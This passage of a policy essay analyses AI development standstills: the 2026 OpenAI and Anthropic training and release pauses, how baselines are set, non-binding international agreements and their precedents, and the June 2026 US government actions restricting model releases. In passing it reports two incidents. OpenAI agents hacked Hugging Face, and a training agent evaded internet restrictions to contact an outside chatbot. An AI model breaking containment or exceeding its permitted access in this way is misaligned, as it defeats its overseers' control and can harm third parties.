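Public release is the easiest of the four to observe, because customers notice when a new model arrives. A freeze on releases reduces opportunities for misuse and costs the developer income. It probably also slows rivals, who learn from each other's products. But the developer can keep training and using stronger models privately, so the public may know less and less about its progress.

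Waiting can still set a company back. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

The wording of a freeze matters because the obvious ways around one are to call a new model an update or to offer it only to selected customers. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's latest hold pauses the "general release" of new frontier models until the company is better at flagging misuse. Tech Trenches describes a hold on "some newer models". Neither description makes clear which models are covered, or whether a launch to a few large clients would count as "general".

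### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own pauses and had an incentive to make them sound substantial. Even taken at face value, the announcements did not make clear exactly what had stopped.

OpenAI announced the first of these standstills on 18 August, after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (RL) on the company's "latest models intended for deployment". OpenAI was also holding back its "largest planned frontier RL run" while it carried out smaller training runs and tests. It had stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then let the work resume case by case. Much of the work on its next model, Astra, was still paused on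 18 August.

An outsider could conclude that some reinforcement learning had stopped for two weeks and that one large run had not gone ahead. But OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause and described it only afterwards, so outsiders could not have watched for a breach. It also did not state the size of the large run or how much "more evidence of alignment" it would need before proceeding. The announcement does not mention a pause in pretraining, and the two-week pause did not cover reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI had no plans to deploy. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

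Others then described the same pause in wider or narrower terms. Altman wrote, "We have paused some frontier RL training", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Two weeks later, CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development". A rival government relying on the second description would have thought OpenAI had paused far more than it had.

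OpenAI's pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run evaded the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training that model for good. It also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026).

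The phrase "with tool-use" could apply only to inference, in which case OpenAI stopped all training of its best models, including pretraining. If it also applies to training and evaluation, OpenAI stopped only the work in which a model operates tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Pretraining could then continue, since at that stage a model mostly learns to predict text. Rediff reported the wider pause. It is safe to conclude that OpenAI had abandoned one run and stopped at least the tool-using work on its top models. "Defined broadly" suggests a wide definition of tool use, but the statement neither gives that definition nor lists the "most capable models". OpenAI would lift the pause after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses.

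Anthropic was clearer about what it was delaying, which was the start of pretraining for its next frontier model. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and is now moving more than 100 others. Reassigning that many people takes them off other work, which makes it less likely that the delay is a sham.

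The delay itself has some outside support. In a filing for its share sale on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had decided to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

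Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic's chips are doing during the delay. The 100,000 chips in the example above could do about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in six weeks, and the delay does not prevent a company from using that compute for reinforcement learning on models it already has. Smaller research runs did continue. But the press soon described the pauses differently. Grande (2026) wrote on the day of Amodei's essay that both companies had paused "the testing and release of models", which leaves out training.

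### The baseline and the start date

The parties also have to agree on what each of them had on the first day, because they will judge later conduct against it. The choice of start date usually favors some parties over others. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, while Anthropic was still waiting to pretrain its next model. A ban on new pretraining from 1 December until early January would not have required Anthropic to give up anything more. Its rivals might reasonably have asked it for a further concession, and Anthropic might have asked for credit for the weeks it had already waited.

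Training runs already under way are the most urgent case. A developer saves a model's weights as it trains, so it can stop partway and resume later, although idle chips cost money. If the parties may finish runs they have started, each has a reason to start one the day before the standstill begins. With 60 days' notice, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete two runs of 10^26 FLOP before then. The parties can discourage this by choosing a baseline date from before the talks became public. They can also let each run continue only up to a stated total of compute.

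The parties to a standstill also have to decide whether its baseline includes models that a company has trained but not released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI officials said that Astra, then unreleased, was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. If a standstill had begun that day, OpenAI could have kept Astra only if the baseline was all trained models rather than just public ones.

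Using public models as the baseline penalises companies that wait before releasing and encourages everyone to launch early. A better agreement would probably let each party keep the models it has already trained and set a separate rule on release. But each party would have to tell the others which unreleased models it has. Otherwise, if a much stronger model appeared during the standstill, rivals could not tell whether its developer had trained it before the start date or broken its promise.

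The parties to a standstill on chips have to decide whether to count those installed, delivered or on order. Counting only installed chips hurts whoever has a large shipment on the way. Counting orders lets a party inflate its baseline by ordering more before the start date. The difference can be large even in a short standstill, since two months of further deliveries add about 26% to a party's compute if it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. One compromise is to let the parties take delivery but leave the new chips switched off. This protects their investment, but they could switch the chips on soon after the standstill broke down, so a rival should include them when it estimates how quickly the other side could get ahead.

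## Choosing the form between governments, and what international law makes of it

Two governments that agree on what to stop must then choose a form for the agreement, and governments increasingly avoid treaties. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 800 joint statements and communiqués that the United States has made with other governments since 1989, and more than 2,400 formal documents that look like treaties but are not meant to bind. The true number of non-binding agreements is higher, because many agencies keep no central file. About 65% of the formal documents collected have a clause on termination or withdrawal. Over the same period, treaties sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under President Clinton to about five under President Obama.

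### What informality buys, and what it costs

The most obvious attraction of a non-binding agreement is that nobody has to ratify it. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In 2015, a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, and he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". A president can also make binding agreements alone, but most commentators think this power covers only a narrow range of subjects. The executive branch claims it can make non-binding agreements on practically anything. Other countries have similar obstacles. A US nuclear regulator told Bradley and colleagues that a Colombian agency needs something like an act of Colombia's Congress to sign a binding agreement.

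Informal agreements are also quicker to make. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the State Department's review of one as an exchange of emails, in which the lawyers approve the draft or ask for "shall" to become "intend to". Informal agreements are easier to leave, which matters to an official who can't be sure of delivering what was agreed. The Environmental Protection Agency prefers non-binding agreements partly because Congress might cut the money for the work.

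Governments can also keep an informal agreement secret. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, as part of settling the Cuban missile crisis. The ambassador later brought him a letter recording the promise, and Kennedy gave it back. The missiles were gone by the following April, and the public did not learn of the bargain for years. A treaty would have made it public, exposing the president to criticism at home and the United States to criticism from its allies.

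These advantages come with a loss of credibility. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) argues that states use treaties to make promises more credible by staking their national reputation on them. States choose informal promises because their status is more ambiguous. That ambiguity lets a government leave with little damage to its reputation, so its partner knows that it might.

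Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), split the choice into three parts: how binding a promise is, how precise it is, and how much power the parties give a third party to interpret and enforce it. A government can be strict on one and lax on another. Softer arrangements are easier to negotiate and leave governments more sovereignty, which makes them attractive when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) argues that states trade legal force against the depth of a promise (how much it changes what they would otherwise do) and against how closely compliance is reviewed. A binding agreement may therefore require less change than a nonbinding pledge. For an AI standstill, a treaty limiting training to a level nobody plans to reach would be worth less than an unsigned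 promise to hold off a training run due to start next week.

Negotiators who want the other side to take a promise seriously still tend to prefer a binding one. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists the reasons. Breaking a binding promise does more damage to a government's reputation and invites penalties, and domestic courts may help to enforce the promise. When President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on nuclear reductions, President Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to constrain the United States.

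Informality weakens a standstill more when one side has to act first. Bradley and colleagues observe that non-binding agreements work well when each side can stop cooperating if the other does, and less well when one side pays a large sum and then waits for the other to perform. A mutual halt to training fits the first case, because either side can resume training if the other does. But if one government has to relax export controls before the other stops anything, it gives up something it may not get back, so it has more reason to ask for a binding agreement.

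In the loosest form, two governments adopt the same policy in parallel without bargaining over it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend this for the American–Chinese talks. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither president made his restraint depend on the other's, and the governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. This form suits a policy both governments want anyway, but not a standstill in which each would rather race if the other held back. In that case, each government's promise has to be conditional on the other's, even if they announce them separately.

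### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The closest precedent for an informal standstill on a technology is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept for almost three years. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting when talks on a test ban opened, if the Soviet Union did the same. He said he would renew the offer each year if the parties were making progress on inspection and disarmament. Britain made a similar offer. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower said the tests released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway.

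All three countries had just finished large series of tests, so they gave up little at first by stopping. The American promise, after one extension, ran out on 31 December 1959. Two days earlier, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would give notice before it did. The Soviet government had said in August that it would not resume unless the Western powers did. Though it now promised only to give notice, the United States went another 20 months without testing, longer than the 14 months its promise not to test had lasted.

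The pause must have held for reasons other than its wording. The talks were continuing, and neither side wanted the blame for ending them. People in many countries were afraid of radioactive fallout. Tests in the atmosphere were also very hard to hide, so they would be detected quickly. Underground tests and those with very low yields were harder to detect. During the pause, American scientists carried out experiments that released nuclear energy equivalent to at most a few pounds of explosive, which the government did not count as weapons tests. France had promised nothing and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

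On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It carried out its first test on 1 September and more than 50 by early November, including the largest explosion ever made. The preparations must have begun long before the announcement. The United States was less ready. It tested underground on 15 September but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until the following April.

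Eisenhower's statement left everyone legally free to test, but a treaty probably would not have stopped Khrushchev either once he thought that testing served him better. The 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A similar clause could have given the Americans a few months' warning in 1961, which matters a great deal when one side has been preparing and the other has not. Warning would matter for the same reason if a company had stopped training but kept its data, chips and staff ready for the next run.

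### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. President Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin each added more cuts in January 1992. The two sides signed no agreement on these cuts and set up no inspections. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

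Although these were reductions, much of what the presidents promised happened quickly. By the middle of 1992, the American weapons had been removed from ships and bases abroad, and the Soviet tactical warheads in the other republics had been moved to Russia. The Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991, so a negotiated treaty would very probably have come too late for its main purpose, to get the warheads under secure control while someone in Moscow could still give the order.

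The informal arrangement worked because each government wanted to cut its weapons whether or not the other followed. Bush's military had little use for short-range nuclear weapons in a Europe without a Warsaw Pact. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had old warheads they could neither guard nor afford. Neither side feared that the other would gain a decisive advantage by being slower to make cuts, a fear that rivals in AI do have about holding back.

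The lack of any data exchange later became a problem, because nobody outside Russia knew how many warheads it had started with or how many it had destroyed. By 2004 American officials were complaining that Russia had not fully kept its promises about ground forces. Russia disagreed, and there was no agreed baseline to settle the dispute. Governments that expect their interests to diverge should therefore write down the numbers while they still agree, though those that expect to keep wanting the same thing can manage without doing so.

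### The cyber-theft pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The White House published it in a fact sheet, and China published it in its own readout of the visit. Bradley and colleagues think the two announcements were probably based on a fuller non-binding agreement that is still undisclosed.

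The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the network break-ins it attributed to groups based in China had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The spoken pledge can explain at most part of this drop, because the decline had begun by the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, and was steepest in the summer before Xi's visit.

The dispute is over what caused the fall in intrusions. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in August 2015 the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control, which would have reduced freelance theft even without his pledge to Obama. Some of the fall may be an illusion, since more skilled hackers are harder to detect. FireEye sees only part of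 the world's networks, and a second company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions into American technology and drug companies beginning the day after the pledge.

Most likely, the threat of sanctions was the main reason China held back, and the pledge gave Xi a dignified way to respond to that threat. That is still useful, because a form that lets a leader concede without appearing to give in can make a concession possible. But the effect faded as relations deteriorated. In November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China was breaking the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long campaign of commercial hacking on behalf of China's security ministry. Because the pledge had no expiry date, China never had to announce that it was leaving, and the United States could only infer this from the break-ins.

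### When an informal promise binds in law

Nobody sued over any of these promises, but a government that says something informal can still find that it has made a legal commitment, because legal force depends less on form than most people expect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever the parties call it and however many documents it consists of. It adds that unwritten agreements, though outside its scope, may still have legal force. International courts have had to decide several times whether an informal promise was binding.

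The clearest case of a binding spoken promise is one Norway made to Denmark. In July 1919 Denmark asked whether Norway would object to Danish claims over the whole of Greenland, and pointed out that Denmark would not obstruct Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. Nils Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister, told the Danish envoy that his government would make no difficulties, and made a note of what he had said. Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931 anyway, and Denmark went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The Court held in 1933 that the reply bound Norway, because a foreign minister had given it on his government's behalf, on a matter within his responsibilities, in answer to another state's official request.

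In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, Australia and New Zealand wanted the International Court of Justice to stop French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court found that these statements, taken together, bound France towards the whole world, even though France had not negotiated them with anyone and nobody had accepted them or given anything in return. It said that such a declaration binds a state only if the state means it to, and that courts should read it narrowly when it limits the state's freedom.

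Many lawyers doubt that France meant to bind itself. The finding let the Court dispose of an awkward case, since France had refused to appear and the tests were apparently over. The Court was stricter in 1986 with Mali, whose president had told a journalist that his country would comply with the findings of a mediation commission in its border dispute with Burkina Faso. The judges held that this did not bind Mali, because the two states could have made an ordinary agreement. Two governments negotiating a standstill are much more like Mali and Burkina Faso than like France, which had no single partner to sign with.

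The other cases concern joint texts. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey stated in a Brussels communiqué, which was neither signed nor initialled, that the Court should decide their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece later relied on the communiqué to bring the case alone. The Court said in 1978 that a communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its actual terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. It found that this one did not commit Turkey to a case brought by Greece alone, partly because the two governments had continued to discuss how to submit the dispute jointly.

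By contrast, the Court held Bahrain to the minutes of a meeting. Its foreign minister had signed them in Doha in December 1990 with his Qatari and Saudi counterparts. They recorded that the Saudi king would keep mediating Bahrain's territorial dispute with Qatar until May 1991, and that the two countries could then take it to the Court. The minister said he had intended only a political understanding and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to agree to more than that. In 1994 the Court ruled that the minutes set out commitments to which both governments had consented, and that the minister, having signed such a text, could not later rely on what he had privately intended.

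Bolivia, by contrast, relied on the quantity of its evidence, arguing that more than a century of notes, declarations and meetings had obliged Chile to negotiate over giving it access to the sea. In 2018 the Court rejected the claim by 12 votes to 3. It found that the documents showed willingness to talk but no promise to reach a particular outcome. It also rejected Bolivia's appeal to legitimate expectations, which it did not accept as a source of obligation between states. Finally, Bolivia invoked estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a clear representation when another state has relied on it to its detriment. The Court found that Bolivia had not shown such reliance.

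These judgments provide a workable test of whether a promise binds a state. The speaker must have authority to commit the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have it because of their office, while a trade official on television probably does not. The state must also have intended to accept a legal duty, which a court will judge from the words and conduct others could see. The words must be clear enough to tell what would break the promise. The result can also depend on who asked for the promise, what they gave in return, whether the parties could easily have signed an agreement, and how they behaved afterwards.

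### The International Law Commission's attempt to draw the line

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law, took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and has made slow progress. In 2025 it could not debate the second report by Mathias Forteau, the member in charge, in full session because its meetings had been shortened (International Law Commission, 2025). In 2026 it provisionally adopted five short draft conclusions, and states discussed its work in the General Assembly's legal committee from 26 to 28 October, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

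The drafts confirm that whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the parties intended. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explains its reasoning in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. A statement in the agreement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question. The committee rejected a stronger wording because the rest of a text might contradict the disclaimer, for example by sending disputes to a tribunal. Leaving out a disclaimer does not make an agreement binding. The title does not settle the question either. In a case between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice found that a document labelled a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

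The drafts give little direct help with an unwritten standstill because they cover only written agreements, though the commentary may mention spoken ones by analogy. Forteau is due in 2027 to propose the indicators of intention for texts without a disclaimer. The Commission also still has to decide what legal consequences a non-binding agreement can have. Its members accept that such an agreement may help to interpret a treaty, but they are more cautious about estoppel and good faith, according to *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, an account by Santalova, an assistant to the Russian member.

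Santalova also reports an exception. Two codes of conduct against piracy, one for West and Central Africa and the other for the western Indian Ocean, state that they are non-binding except for one provision, which covers mutual assistance in the first and consultations in the second. Forteau had written that any binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty, but he promised to deal with such cases in the commentary. Governments could use the same design to keep a standstill non-binding while accepting a legal duty to give, say, 60 days' notice before resuming. That duty would be fairly light, and the Americans had no such guarantee of notice in 1961. But it would bring back some of the approvals that governments had chosen an informal agreement to avoid.

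### The American duty to tell Congress

The United States has made it harder to keep non-binding agreements secret. Until 2023, the executive branch had to report only binding agreements to Congress. A law passed in December 2022 and in effect since September 2023 requires it to report and publish a non-binding agreement if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy. The same requirement applies to other non-binding agreements if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks for them in writing. Each department that makes such agreements must also name an official responsible for compliance.

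A standstill on AI with a major rival would surely be significant, but the law exempts agreements made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. These are the bodies most likely to handle a secret arrangement about compute. The Defense Department accounts for 540 of the formal agreements in the collection by Bradley and colleagues, more than any other agency, and had identified some 6,000 documents that might fall within their request. A spoken understanding leaves no agreed text to publish. A president could keep an understanding unwritten for that reason, but might then find it harder to hold the other side to what it had said.

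Reporting an agreement to Congress does not mean Congress has to approve it, and publishing it may make a standstill stronger. If legislators and companies know what the president agreed to, they can notice when the other country breaks the agreement and complain when their own does.

### Two presidents agree aloud

Suppose the American president meets the president of another country. Afterwards the American tells reporters, "We've agreed that neither of us will train beyond today's level for the next six months." The other president says, "That is our common understanding." They sign nothing. Three months later a company in the other country begins a training run twice as large as any before it. Has that country broken international law?

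Both presidents have the authority to commit their states. They may lack the power under domestic law to stop a private company, but a state generally cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. That lack of power matters more as evidence of intent, because a president who had no statute for halting training is less likely to have meant to guarantee a halt.

The words "we've agreed" support the argument that the presidents intended the promise to bind, but "common understanding" could mean almost anything. Neither president mentioned law. They had two hours, staff and lawyers, and could have signed a short text if they had wanted an obligation. A court would probably treat their not doing so as evidence against an intention to be bound, as in Mali's case. The American president would also have had a domestic reason to keep the promise political, because binding agreements made without Congress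 are open to challenge.

The wording is clear about time but little else. "Today's level" could refer to the largest run so far, the largest run in each country, or the capability of the best model. If the new run is twice the size of any earlier one, it breaks the promise under the first two readings, but it might not under the third if the resulting model is no more capable than existing ones.

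The context is mixed. The promise is mutual, and if American companies have left chips idle because of it, the United States can show that it relied on the promise to its detriment, which Bolivia could not show. It would still need a clear representation to rely on. The promise is probably not legally binding, though a good lawyer could argue that it is. Small changes to the scenario would make the answer more certain.

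| Change to the story | Effect on the legal argument |
|---|---|
| The presidents sign a page limiting every run to 10^26 FLOP until a named date | Much stronger, as with the Doha minutes |
| The page adds that it is not legally binding | Normally decides the matter against an obligation |
| The second president gives the promise in reply to an official request, in return for access to chips | Stronger, and closer to Ihlen's reply |
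| Each government publishes a readout, and only one mentions training | Weaker, since the shared intention is in doubt |
| The second president later tells parliament that the country has accepted a legal duty | Stronger, because conduct afterwards is evidence of intention |

Whether the promise was binding would matter mainly for how the United States could respond to a breach. If the second country were China, a dispute over even a binding promise would not easily reach a court, because neither China nor the United States accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. But if China broke a binding promise, the United States could suspend another obligation it owed China, such as a tariff commitment, in proportion to the breach. If the promise was only political, the United States could still do anything it was already free to do, including letting its own companies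 train again.

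## When a government asks a company to hold back

Even a binding promise between two governments restrains AI only if the companies that build it hold back. A government can order a company to stop if it has the legal power, or it can ask. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models and, within two weeks, asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model.

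### June 2026, day by day

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that the order created no rights enforceable in court. The framework was not due until 1 August, so in June companies had no rules to follow yet.

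Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, first spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw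 both models, an Anthropic source told Axios, but Anthropic left them up.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the passage quoted by News Times (2026), Lutnick required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign person could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched both models off for everyone.

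The two sides still disagree about what the government had asked for. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included a demand to pull the model but no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither side has published a record of the call. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had first sought a voluntary pause and, if so, when and with what evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

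By then the government was already in talks with OpenAI about GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cyber security and science policy asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff about the request on 24 June and spoke the same day to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Lutnick also warned Altman not to release the model to the public without approval, although OpenAI had already agreed to wait.

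OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it was doing so "at their request", called this a "short-term step", and said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

| Model | Held back from | Who cleared it | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Lutnick, by letter of 26 June | From 26 June, for a list of approved organisations |
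| Fable 5 | 12 June | Lutnick, by letter of 30 June | 1 July, for the public worldwide |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, when the preview began | The administration; Altman named Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross | 9 July, for the public |

Most of what the public knows comes from the two companies and from leaks. The government did not publish its order to Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time. Reporters later saw or quoted the letters. Lutnick confirmed on X that he had relaxed the controls on Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No text of the request to OpenAI has appeared.

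OpenAI's accounts leave it unclear whether the government could block a customer. In its post, OpenAI says only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, which broke the story. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports a third version from OpenAI, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. Only the memo makes clear that OpenAI would have had to leave out a customer if an official objected.

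### How the order ended

The order against Anthropic gave way to something closer to an informal understanding. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 go to the listed organisations but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement but reserved the right to bring it back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

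Those commitments are unclear. Lutnick's letter lists three: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four: early government access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The promise of computing power has no obvious counterpart in the letter. If Anthropic provided less than officials expected, they could accuse it of breaking its commitments, and Anthropic could answer that this was never one of them. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

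Anthropic also changed its product by training a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of attempts. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If that is right, the order caused an 18-day interruption but improved security only a little.

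### Why OpenAI complied without an order

Altman told his staff that a staggered launch was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on what he thought would happen if OpenAI refused. After the order against Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think it could receive the next order.

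A rough calculation shows how strong the threat had to be. Suppose that complying costs d days of general sales, and that refusing brings an order with probability p, which then costs D days. If complying removes the risk of an order, it is the cheaper choice when

**p × D > d.**

Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview, so the expected delay, d, was about 14 days. Anthropic's models had by then been off the market for 12 days with no end date. If OpenAI feared a six-week shutdown, it should have complied as long as it thought the chance of an order was above one in three. The preview actually lasted 13 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18, which raises the threshold to 72%. But withdrawing a product for a day does more damage than delaying it for a day, because people already rely on it, so the real threshold was probably much lower.

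There is also evidence that OpenAI had reasons to hold back besides the threat. According to Axios' source, it had begun working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic. It had its own worries about the model, and in its post it gave uncertainty about misuse as a reason for a phased release. It also wanted a say in the framework the agencies were designing. And with Fable 5 unavailable, OpenAI lost fewer customers to its closest rival while it waited.

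OpenAI was probably willing to cooperate before the order, but the order made the consequences of refusing look much worse. It seems less likely that the company would have let officials approve its customers one by one without the example of Anthropic. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios on 13 June.

The arrangement was also one-sided. OpenAI held back public release, though it kept training and using its models, and the government is not known to have promised anything in return. The only thing binding OpenAI to wait until 9 July was the expectation of what might follow if it didn't.

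### Cooperation or pressure

Those who think the request was sensible can point to how quickly it worked. The government had no framework, the models had new and dangerous skills, and writing rules would have taken months. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers answered its questions in Washington. About 20 partners used the model in the meantime (Quartz, 2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company dealt with them. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He called government testing good as long as the process is "understandable, fair and quick".

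The process was quick, but its fairness and clarity are much more doubtful. Altman did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell whether two weeks of review made the model safer. The process had no published criteria and no appeal. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. They also report that critics warn officials with such power can favour some companies over others. Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement on 2 June, but within a month two of the country's leading developers needed official clearance to sell their best models.

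The government had combined safety testing with choosing customers. In a post on X quoted by TechCentral, Altman accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". His distinction seems right, because testing looks for defects that the company can fix, whereas choosing customers decides which firms get better tools than their competitors. A firm left off the list may never learn why. The executive order does provide for developers and officials to select early partners together, but for a voluntary programme that did not yet exist.

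Anthropic similarly believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Unwritten guidance on chips

Governments have used the same method on computing power. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had told firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, though the regulator published no such instruction.

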